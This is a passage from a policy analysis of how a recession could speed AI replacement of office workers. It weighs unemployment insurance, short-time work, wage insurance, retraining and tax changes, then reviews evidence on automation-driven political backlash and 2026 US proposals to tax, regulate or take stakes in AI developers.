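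The comparison probably overstates the losses somewhat, because it leaves out people who quit or lost their jobs in smaller cuts. It also covers layoffs for any reason, so it does not show whether workers replaced by machines do worse than others. But the gap in losses between recessions and expansions is large and persists for decades.

Young people can suffer similar losses without being laid off. *Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2018) compared Americans who entered the labor market between 1976 and 2015 in states and years with different unemployment rates. Starting in a weak market reduced earnings for about ten years. A recession that raised unemployment by three percentage points cost new entrants about 60 percent of one year's earnings in total. At first the loss came from both lower employment and lower wages, and later it came mainly from lower wages.

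The survey data do not record when or where people started work, so Schwandt and von Wachter estimated the year from age and schooling, and for the place they used the state where people lived when surveyed. Correcting for moves between states gave very similar results.

The losses were largest for nonwhite workers and people who had not finished high school. Food stamps offset part of these losses, mostly for people without a college education. If AI reduces hiring for entry-level office jobs in a recession, graduates could lose more than they did in past recessions, and the existing safety net would do little to help them.

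### Longer unemployment insurance

In her 2024 IMF speech, Gopinath called for three kinds of preparation: tax systems that do not favor automation, more support for workers, and closer supervision of how financial firms use AI. The tax changes and worker support directly concern jobs. The supervision, which would include testing AI models against unfamiliar events, is meant to keep a downturn from getting worse. She warned that governments with high debts would find it harder to pay for support once a crisis had begun.

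Gopinath recommended more generous unemployment insurance that covers more people and is easier to carry from job to job. The insurance gives people time to find a suitable job instead of taking the first one offered, so it may reduce the fall in wages that automation causes.

Longer unemployment benefits can also keep people in the labor force. Levy Yeyati cites research on Americans who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. About 9.3 percent of them stopped looking for work each month, and ten more weeks of benefits reduced that share by half a percentage point. A related study found that longer benefits had little effect on how quickly people found jobs.

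Other research finds that generous benefits do make people stay unemployed longer. In *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?*, Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre estimate that each extra dollar of benefits costs the government $1.50 to $2.50 once this longer unemployment is included. Staying unemployed longer does less harm in a recession, because when jobs are scarce, a person who searches less leaves more openings for others. When Austria greatly extended benefits for one large group, workers outside the group found jobs faster.

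Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, up from a maximum of 26 weeks now (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The rate passed 8.5 percent after the 2007–2009 recession but peaked at 6.3 percent after the 2001 recession. A recession that mainly hit office workers might therefore never trigger the full 52 weeks.

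Longer unemployment benefits cushion job loss but do not preserve jobs, so they slow useful change only to the extent that people take longer to move to new work. They may even speed up the replacement of workers with AI, because firms can dismiss staff more easily when the government supports those workers and the firms' own insurance premiums do not rise. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well.

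### Short-time work

Under a short-time work scheme, a firm cuts hours instead of jobs, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. An insurer with 100 clerks and a fifth less work could put everyone on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20 people. In Italy, the scheme covers 80 percent of the pay for the lost day, up to a limit. In April 2020, more than 16 percent of working-age people in Germany, Britain, France and Italy were on such schemes. About half of American states have such a scheme, but few firms use it.

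The evidence that these schemes save jobs in ordinary recessions is good. Giupponi and colleagues describe three studies of the Great Recession:

- In Switzerland, firms whose applications succeeded dismissed far fewer people than similar firms whose applications failed. The scheme paid for itself, partly because fewer people claimed unemployment benefits.
- In Italy, firms that used the scheme reduced hours per employee by 40 percent and had about 40 percent more employees than they would have had without it. Each euro paid to workers cost the government about €1.40.
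- In France, the scheme also had large effects on employment. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, find that it saved jobs at badly hit firms but also paid others that would have kept their staff anyway.

Short-time work schemes work less well when the damage lasts. Three years after joining one, German workers had regained their earlier earnings. In Italy, where the recession lasted longer, workers still earned 30 percent less, and their earnings were approaching those of people who had lost their jobs.

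If AI can do the work of 20 clerks, the insurer will not need their fifth day of work when business recovers. Short-time work would then only delay their replacement, but the delay could still help. If six clerks left in the meantime, the insurer would dismiss 14 people instead of 20, and those 14 would be looking for work in a better job market. But if the subsidy ended for every firm in the same month, the layoffs would still come in a burst, only later.

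The objection that preserving jobs slows useful change is strongest here. The subsidy keeps people at firms that no longer need them when growing firms could hire them. In Italy, wider use of short-time work made it slightly harder for others to find jobs. Short-time work might also help firms automate. A clerk's idle day gives the insurer time to test software while the government pays most of the cost. A government that wanted to save the job would need to ask what the firm planned to do afterward.

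### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. A US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or older up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 a year could receive up to $4,000 a year. Younger workers in the program got longer unemployment benefits but had to take training.

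*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which they became eligible for wage insurance. It adjusted for disability benefits also becoming easier to get at 50. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, though the effect had faded by the fourth. It also raised total earnings over four years by more than $18,000, compared with average earnings of about $69,000 for those just too young to qualify. The government recovered more through extra tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits than it paid out in wage insurance.

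People earned more mainly because they went back to work sooner. They were no more likely to change industry, and there was no sign that they settled for worse jobs. The results were similar in areas with high and low unemployment, so the program might also help in a recession. But it was small, and if millions of people were eligible, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. The workers studied were also around 50, and younger workers may gain less. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects.

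Wage insurance cushions job loss without preserving old jobs. It pays people only once they have started a new job, so it should speed up useful change. Gopinath suggested that governments consider it, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to it as quick support while retraining takes effect.

### Retraining capacity

In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling retraining capacity cuts the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path from 7.2 to 3.4 percent. It also cuts the cost that a worker displaced at the peak imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. But governments need time to find instructors and open courses. If capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the productivity gain needed falls only to 6.5 percent. A government that waits for the recession before expanding training will probably be too late for many of the people who need it.

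In the 2024 program year, only 37,119 displaced American workers received training under the main federal program, equal to less than 1% of a burst of five million job losses. Most people find new work without formal training, so this figure does not measure the country's total capacity to get people back to work.

Training is also a popular idea. Gopinath called for heavier investment in it, citing Singapore, which offers every adult training grants throughout their working life. Many recent bills in Congress on AI and jobs would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

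The evidence on results is weaker. Hyman and colleagues note that training does less for older workers and tends to raise employment less, and more slowly, than wage insurance did. In an opinion piece for the Hudson Institute, Solon and Gramm go further, arguing that past programs did little for the workers they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else, but that is too sweeping. Workers who retrain also need savings to live on and some idea of which jobs will exist afterward. AI makes those jobs harder to predict, since it may become able to do them too.

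If retraining works, it shortens the time that workers replaced by AI spend without a job, which makes rapid change easier to bear, but it does not preserve their old jobs.

### Taxes that favor automation

Gopinath cited IMF research showing that several countries, including the United States, Germany and Singapore, put lower taxes on investment in software and equipment that replaces workers than on investment in software and equipment that helps them. She asked governments to reconsider these tax advantages but did not ask for a special tax on AI.

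Removing a tax advantage for automation could keep some firms from replacing workers, but mainly where automation is expensive and barely worthwhile. In the original example, the distributor automated in a slump because spending $1.0 million, $900,000 of it upfront, would save it $1.14 million. If losing a tax advantage raised the upfront cost by 20 percent, the total would be $1.18 million and the distributor would wait. With cheap AI, the upfront cost was only $100,000, so a 20 percent increase would not change the decision. A firm that pays for AI by use also gains little from tax breaks on investment. But it pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages and not on an AI subscription, so taxing the two equally would mean changing payroll taxes too.

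This would prevent some useful automation. Gopinath accepts that favorable taxes could be justified if automation benefited society enough, but doubts that it does, given the risk of long disruptions to the job market. Losing useful automation is less of a concern here than with short-time work, because a firm could still automate whenever the savings covered the full cost.

In a recession, governments may be tempted to offer firms tax breaks for investment. In 2002 and 2008, the United States let firms deduct the cost of new equipment and software from their taxable income sooner. Doing this again would make it cheaper to replace staff just when dismissed workers would have the most trouble finding other work.

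## How job loss and automation turn into political anger

Unemployment benefits and retraining can soften the loss of a job, but they do not determine who or what people blame for it. Suppose an insurer dismisses a claims clerk in a recession and gives the work to AI. This leads to political pressure over AI only if the clerk sees AI as the cause, acts on the grievance with other people, and finds a party or campaign that will take it up. Any of these steps can fail. The clerk may blame the recession, lose interest in politics, or vote for a party that promises to cut immigration and does not oppose AI.

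### Machine breaking in hard times

The Luddite attacks, in which English textile workers smashed machines between 1811 and 1813, began during a trade slump. The war with Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods, the United States had stopped importing them, and poor harvests had made bread expensive. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks started, knitters broke stocking frames, which their trade had used for generations. They were angry at employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship or used the frames to make shoddy goods. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, workers attacked newer machines that were replacing them. The slump probably contributed to both kinds of attack, but the timing alone does not show how much.

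British workers had good reason to worry about machines. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 14 percent. Almost none of these workers could vote, and unions were illegal. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) describes how they petitioned Parliament and rioted instead. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, a larger force than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808, and the machines stayed in use.

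The Swing riots of 1830 provide better evidence on causation. They began in Kent that August and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials. Many of the rioters were farm laborers who had earned up to half their winter income by threshing (beating grain out of its husks). A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

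In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. But farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so this comparison could understate the machines' effect on rioting.

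To get around this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by their soil. The early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Farmers in parishes with lighter soil therefore bought more machines for a reason that had little to do with local discontent, and these parishes had not been more riotous before 1830. They estimated that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832.

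The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is too large to take literally. The records contain about 600 machines, which would imply some 3,900 riots, more than actually happened. Each recorded machine probably stands for several others that nobody advertised. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 11 percent had an advertisement mentioning one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the effect per machine would be roughly 0.7 riots, still more than twice the average of 0.3 per parish. The poor harvest of 1830 may also have hurt wheat districts more than others, which would weaken the soil comparison.

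Whether workers had another way to make a living also mattered. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method here.

The machines had been spreading for two decades when the riots began, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. This fits the idea that people tolerate labor-saving machines until times are hard. By analogy, the same amount of automation should cause more anger in a recession, when displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to.

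But the analogy has limits. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines created no skilled jobs to replace it. If AI quickly eliminated five million jobs in the United States, it would directly affect about 3 percent of the workforce, and those workers would be spread over many places.

### Robots and the vote

Workers who lose out today can vote against the government instead of burning barns. Frey and colleagues tested whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win in 2016. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots per thousand workers that each American industry had added between 2011 and 2015. They then compared that exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

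Without adjustments, the Republican share rose 1.3 percentage points more in a county with high exposure (75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (25th percentile). Adjusting for demographics, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states shrinks the gap to about 0.4 points. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of about 0.9 points, for which they predict each area's exposure from its industries in 1980 so that recent local shocks do not distort the result.

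They then calculated who would have won if robot exposure had risen 95 percent less. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the smaller adjusted estimate.

| State | Trump's actual margin | With the preferred estimate | With the smaller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.2% | −3.8% | −1.4% |
| Wisconsin | +0.8% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | +0.7% | −0.01% | +0.4% |

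With the preferred estimate, Hillary Clinton wins all three states and the presidency, though she wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points. With the smaller estimate, Trump loses only Michigan and still wins the election. The evidence that robots affected some votes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they changed who won. Some of the effect could also come from Trump's campaign against the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which may have appealed to voters in areas that make cars. The car industry uses many robots, and the adjustment for Chinese imports would not capture that appeal.

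European evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated each person's vulnerability using the jobs that similar people had held in the region before robots spread, how easy those jobs were to automate, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. This avoids relying on people's current jobs, which automation may already have changed.

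The data cover Western Europe from the late 1990s to 2016. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers teach, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. The difference is large because average support was about 5 percent. The more exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

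The link remains after adjusting for traditional values, globalization and hostility to immigrants. But education and other personal characteristics help determine a person's estimated risk and influence votes directly, so the result depends on how well the adjustments separate the effect of risk from the effects of those characteristics. Neither robot study tests whether the effect is stronger in a recession.

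### Recessions with and without a financial crisis

The best evidence on the politics of a downturn itself is *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), which covers 827 national elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by 30 percent on average, which would take a party from 6 percent of the vote to 7.8. Far-left parties did not gain as much. Governments' majorities shrank, and there were many more strikes, riots and demonstrations.

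Ordinary recessions had little or no effect of this kind, and severe slumps without a financial crash had much weaker political effects than those with one. This counts against the idea that any recession would set off a political revolt, whatever firms did with AI. Even after banking crises, the upheaval is mostly temporary. Cohen-Setton, in an article for the think tank Bruegel, cites the same researchers' finding that far-right voting is back near its historical average after a decade.

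Banking crises often hit many countries at once, as in the 1930s and 2008, so the study has fewer independent cases than elections. It also leaves out stock market crashes that do not bring down banks. A collapse in AI shares like the dot-com crash would therefore not be among the crises with large political effects, though it might be if it ruined lenders. Such a crisis could also give voters an unusually clear culprit if the companies whose debts caused it were selling the software that replaced workers. This is speculation, because no past crisis has had that combination.

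### Whom people blame

People who lose work sometimes blame technology. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work. Thirty-five percent said jobs being replaced by technology was a major or minor reason they weren't working, and 32 percent said the same of jobs going overseas. The most common reason, at 66 percent, was a lack of good jobs. Yet Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign. He promised to bring back mining and factory jobs, many of which machines had taken over, so exposure to robots could win him votes even though robots were not a campaign issue.

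Workers can also blame people who had nothing to do with their job loss. The 2025 preprint *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* found that Europeans in 26 countries were more likely to support the radical right if their occupations were more exposed to AI. It suggests that these workers wrongly blamed migration and had lost trust in politics. The study used surveys that measured attitudes but did not track what happened to each person's job, so it cannot show that AI had harmed anyone.

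*No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, reports three survey experiments on American workers. Reading about automation convinced people that it threatened American jobs, but barely changed their views on welfare, immigration or trade. If misplaced blame were the main problem, this information should have changed their politics.

Zhang's results are strong evidence against the idea that awareness of automation alone produces a backlash. They do not contradict the voting studies, which measure what happened in places and occupations where robots were spreading. Reading a few paragraphs about automation is very different from losing a job or watching a town's main employer shrink. But the results suggest that campaigners who want people to blame AI will need more than information.

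Broad public support for limits on automation is not new either. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 58 percent of Americans said there should be a cap on how many jobs companies can automate, even with machines that are "better and cheaper than humans". Another 41 percent thought businesses were justified in replacing people if machines did a better job at lower cost. People can hold such views for years without choosing a candidate because of them.

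*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides newer evidence from a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey and has an interest in the subject. Workers were asked how large a guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, would persuade them to leave their jobs. Most said they would leave for their full salary, but one in five said they would stay even if offered 120 percent.

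About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the money. The others cared more about purpose, colleagues or status, and white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to do so. Those who worked mainly for money were the most negative about AI's political effects overall. But among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, the other three groups reacted more strongly and became more likely to see the political system as "rigged".

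This suggests that benefits alone may not prevent anger, even if they replace most of a worker's income. But the survey shows only an association at one point in time, and people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

### From grievance to organized opposition

Losing a job can make people less politically active. The Institute for the Future of Work notes in a summary of research on automation and voting that radical-right parties do best among people who fear moving down in society. People already in hardship tend toward apathy. In a recession, people who keep their jobs but see colleagues lose theirs could therefore have the larger political effect, also because there would be many more of them.

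Unions once gave both groups a way to act together. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) studied 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. So automation can weaken the organizations best placed to oppose it. Stanig told PsyPost he suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why anger over automation has helped the right, but this was not a finding of the voting study.

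People who are already organized can win concessions quickly. Hollywood's screenwriters, who had a strong union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over pay and the use of AI. The studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. A laid-off claims clerk in the United States usually has no union and, without a job, cannot strike.

Opponents of data centers have a different advantage, because a town or county often has to approve construction. In a 2025 report, Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states opposing data centers. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in less than a year.

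These groups mostly object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills and the loss of open land, so their success is poor evidence of anger about jobs. It does show that people with varied complaints can hurt AI companies when they can influence a local decision. A recession could bring displaced workers into these campaigns. It could also weaken the campaigns, because towns short of money would find construction jobs and tax revenue harder to refuse.

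### What parties offer

Few politicians have made AI and jobs a central issue. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The share that dealt with AI and work rose but was still below 1 percent in 2026. The table shows how often each kind of response came up when politicians proposed one.

| Response | Share of mentions |
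|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as benefits or a basic income | 2.3% |

The radical left calls most clearly for restricting AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to pause new AI data centers. Social democrats see both threats and opportunities but lean toward adoption, and greens are divided.

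The radical right sides with the mainstream right in favoring AI adoption, even though the workers most exposed to robots have been more likely to vote for the radical right. If these voters remain loyal, their anger could raise the vote for parties that want AI to spread faster. But parties can change their positions, and the speeches come from a period without mass AI layoffs. Opposition parties already describe AI as a threat more often than governing parties do, and a recession would give many of them more reason to do so and job losses to campaign on.

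### If the people affected are office workers

Educated workers have usually gained from new technology and supported mainstream parties. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) examines whether this changes when they feel at risk. It uses an OECD survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents rated how likely it was that their job would be "replaced by a robot, computer software, an algorithm, or artificial intelligence" within five years. About a third of people with degrees thought it likely, a similar share to people without degrees.

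Graduates were less likely than non-graduates to support a populist right party, but the gap was smaller among people who felt at risk of being replaced. Graduates' odds of support were about 37 percent lower among people who did not feel at risk and only about 20 percent lower among those who did. The main analysis showed no significant effect on graduates' support for the left. As with the Jacobs survey, the direction of cause is uncertain.

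Other research finds the opposite. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses surveys and experiments in Western Europe, found that workers more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its explanation is that many of these workers expect AI to raise their pay. Both findings could be right, because highly exposed workers include people who will gain from AI as well as people who will lose. In a recession with widespread office layoffs, more of them might think AI is hurting them, and their politics could change quickly.

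Automation may not make workers more authoritarian, although some accounts of automation and populism assume it does. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) followed British workers from 1991 to 2008 and found no significant shift toward authoritarian values among those in routine jobs.

Office workers would have some political advantages over the factory workers who lost jobs to robots. Graduates vote more often, and many know how to run a campaign, write to a newspaper or bring a lawsuit. But they are spread across large cities, many of which vote heavily for one party, so a swing of one percentage point there may decide fewer elections than it did in Michigan.

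The table lists whom they might blame. These are inferences from the evidence above and from the nature of office work, since no country has yet had mass layoffs caused by AI.

| Target | Why people might blame it | What might deflect the blame |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | They are few, rich and well known | Most displaced workers have never dealt with them |
| Employers | They decide whom to dismiss | Former colleagues may defend the cuts to protect their own jobs |
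| Governments | Voters often punish whoever is in power during a recession | The main rival party may support AI just as much |
| Immigrants | Radical-right parties already offer this explanation | Many displaced office workers will not have competed with recent immigrants |
| Foreign trade | Employers may move office work abroad while they automate | Tariffs on goods do little to protect office jobs |

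Governments would probably face the anger first, because voters can remove them without agreeing on what caused the layoffs. How much of it reached AI developers would depend partly on how employers explained the layoffs. A company that attributes its layoffs to AI to please investors also gives the people it dismissed, and everyone who reads about them, a reason to blame AI. If many companies did this in a recession, people could blame AI for more layoffs than it caused.

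## What a recession would lead governments to ask of AI developers

Politicians have already written many of the laws that workers might want if they lose their jobs and blame AI. The table gives one proposal for each kind of demand, with its status in early December 2026.

| Demand | Proposal and sponsor | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report AI-related layoffs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley, Warner) | Large employers and federal agencies | Introduced November 2025, sent to committee |
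| Pay tax on AI use | AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | AI developers and sellers | Introduced August 2026, sent to committees |
| Give the public a stake | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Introduced June 2026 |
| Pay for data centers' power | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Heinrich, Capito, Whitehouse, Lee) | Data-center operators | Passed by both chambers, awaiting signature |
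| Keep AI out of some jobs | "Human Reserved" jobs (Bill Gates) | Employers | An idea in an essay |
| Support displaced workers | Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Companies that gain most from AI | Introduced September 2026 |

The only bill to pass Congress also makes data centers easier to build. Any of the other bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

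### Reporting layoffs

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require major companies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). The department would publish the results.

New York already asks employers announcing a large layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers who tick that checkbox, added to the form in March 2025, must name the technology. A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had cited AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

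Companies mention AI more often in public announcements of job cuts. A report cited by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) counted 54,694 American job losses in 2025 for which employers mentioned AI, about 5 percent of the 1.1 million cuts announced. At that rate, roughly eight of the 160 New York companies would have ticked the box. The two counts cover different employers, but companies may also be more willing to cite AI to investors than on a government form.

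The form would be even less informative in a recession. The insurer that bought claims software in a boom and dismissed its spare clerks in the slump could cite falling sales, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise. Instead of asking firms for causes, officials would do better to ask for facts, such as headcounts by occupation, the date a firm began using AI for that work, and, later, whether it had refilled the posts. Headcounts would also help officials identify firms that had stopped hiring, which layoff notices don't cover.

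### Taxing profits or taxing use

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to tax AI use and spend the money on public jobs. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of his bill, explains that a developer would owe whichever of these is larger:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process
- 3 percent of what it earns from AI services and certain deals with related companies

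These rates apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent. Above that, they rise with unemployment. The money would pay local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and home building. Companies that run freely downloadable models themselves would pay the tax if they used the models to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

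Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for a tax on tokens and robots in an August 2026 essay. He argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", since a firm can usually write off a robot right away (Fortune, 2026). He wants the tax to slow automation a little and fund retraining, without discouraging purely beneficial uses of AI.

In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Casar argues that a tax on AI use works "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit".

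| | Good year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Costs | $9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Profit | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Revenue from a 21% tax on profit | $210 million | $63 million |
| Revenue from a 3% tax on sales | $300 million | $270 million |

The profit tax loses 70 percent of its revenue just as more people need help, while the sales tax loses 10 percent. But the sales tax takes most of the developer's remaining profit. If unemployment pushed the sales tax rate up to 4 percent, the tax would come to $360 million, more than the developer's profit, and the developer would have to raise prices or borrow. Higher prices would hurt struggling customers, including firms that use AI to help their staff and haven't laid anyone off.

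Casar says the tax would also slow job loss, but the starting rates are too low to do much. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI that replaces a $50,000 worker costs $15,000 a year, and it would take a tax of another $15,000 to stop firms from automating too much. A 3 percent tax on that AI would raise $450. If a public job cost $60,000 a year with benefits, $450 would pay for about two days of work. The tax would also collect money from AI that displaces nobody, but employing most of the people who lost their jobs would require a great deal of that revenue or much higher rates.

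The tax on transactions would also come too late for a short recession. It would start a year after the bill became law, and a recession as short as those of 1990–91 and 2001 would be over by then. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and AI companies would surely ask it to do so in a deep recession.

Another proposal, drafted by Senator Brian Schatz, would automatically set off a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters (Kumaresan, 2026, *AI Tax Coming?*). Past unemployment rates suggest that the response would have begun in mid-2002, about seven months after the 2001 recession ended, and at the end of 2008, a year after the Great Recession began. Both dates are late, but Congress has often taken longer to act without a trigger.

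Tax experts have other objections, which Leddy collects in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that an AI tax would slow adoption and might still raise too little, and they prefer broader changes to capital taxes. The Tax Foundation criticizes proposals by Warner and Ron Wyden to stop companies from deducting the full cost of data centers at once, arguing that companies could build them abroad instead. A tax on AI sold to American customers would be harder to escape, as long as it also covered foreign sellers.

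Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered her questions about whether they supported the proposals in Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes Gates's tax but told reporters he was "perfectly fine" with taxing the very rich more, according to another Fortune article (2026).

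### Owning part of the companies

Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in the companies. President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership and planned to discuss it with AI companies in June 2026, although Stan notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism existed. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) that OpenAI later discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake.

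A public stake in an AI developer would protect workers much better in a recession caused by AI replacing them than in one caused by an AI investment bust. If AI replaced workers while its developers prospered, the stake would gain value as more people lost their jobs. If a bust cut the share price by 60 percent, a 5 percent stake in a company worth $850 billion would fall from $42.5 billion to $17 billion, and the government would have to sell at the low price to raise money for displaced workers.

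### Limits on data centers and on uses

Anger about data centers grew during the 2026 midterm elections, and Congress responded by making companies pay more and helping them build faster. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the House by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, and Trump has pledged to sign it, as Blum reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026). The act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits.

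In return, large data centers would have to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Supporters estimate that the centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" that overrides the few powers local governments have over big technology companies (*AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

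The payment rules could matter most in an investment bust. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines for a data center whose owner then goes bankrupt. If the owner paid in advance, the loss falls on the owner and its lenders. Otherwise, the utility's other customers may have to pay. A ban on new data centers would change little in a bust, because companies would already be canceling them. In a recession caused by displacement, a ban might slow AI's spread but would also put construction workers out of work.

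Bill Gates has proposed limiting what AI may do, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). Some "Human Reserved" jobs would stay with people permanently, while others would be protected temporarily, such as those of factory workers near the end of their careers. Temporary protection suits a recession because it would delay replacement until other jobs were easier to find. But it could not make firms keep staff they had no work for, so inspectors would have to determine whether a dismissed clerk's work had gone to AI or disappeared.

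### Paying to support displaced workers

*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's bill to create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies benefiting most from AI. The fund could help in a recession if it had already built up reserves. If it depended on each year's contributions, its income could fall during a recession, as tax revenue can.

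Two House members, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would instead reward employers with a tax credit covering 30 percent of the cost of training staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, Osmonbekov reports. A firm would have to spend more than $8,000 on one person to receive the full amount. Few firms with falling sales would do that, and the credit would not help people they have already dismissed.

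Most of these proposals would make AI developers or data-center operators pay, although employers decide whom to dismiss. This makes the money easier to collect, because there are few large developers and they already count tokens to bill their customers. But a developer would pay the same whether its customers retrained their clerks or dismissed them.

Germany puts the duty on employers. A firm planning large layoffs generally has to negotiate a social plan with its works council, the staff's elected representatives, and the plan usually includes severance pay. The duty applies whether AI or weak sales caused the layoffs, so nobody has to prove which. But it makes layoffs most expensive when firms have the least money, and staff without a works council do not get the same protection.

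### Pressure to protect AI companies

A recession would also give governments reasons to ask less of AI developers. The Trump administration showed how much it cares about the industry's share prices in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a personal scandal. Trump pressed the board to take Huang back and, after it did, told CNBC, "I convinced them." *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) explains that Trump had staked the country's growth on AI and feared that Huang's departure was hurting the stock market and could help China overtake the United States.

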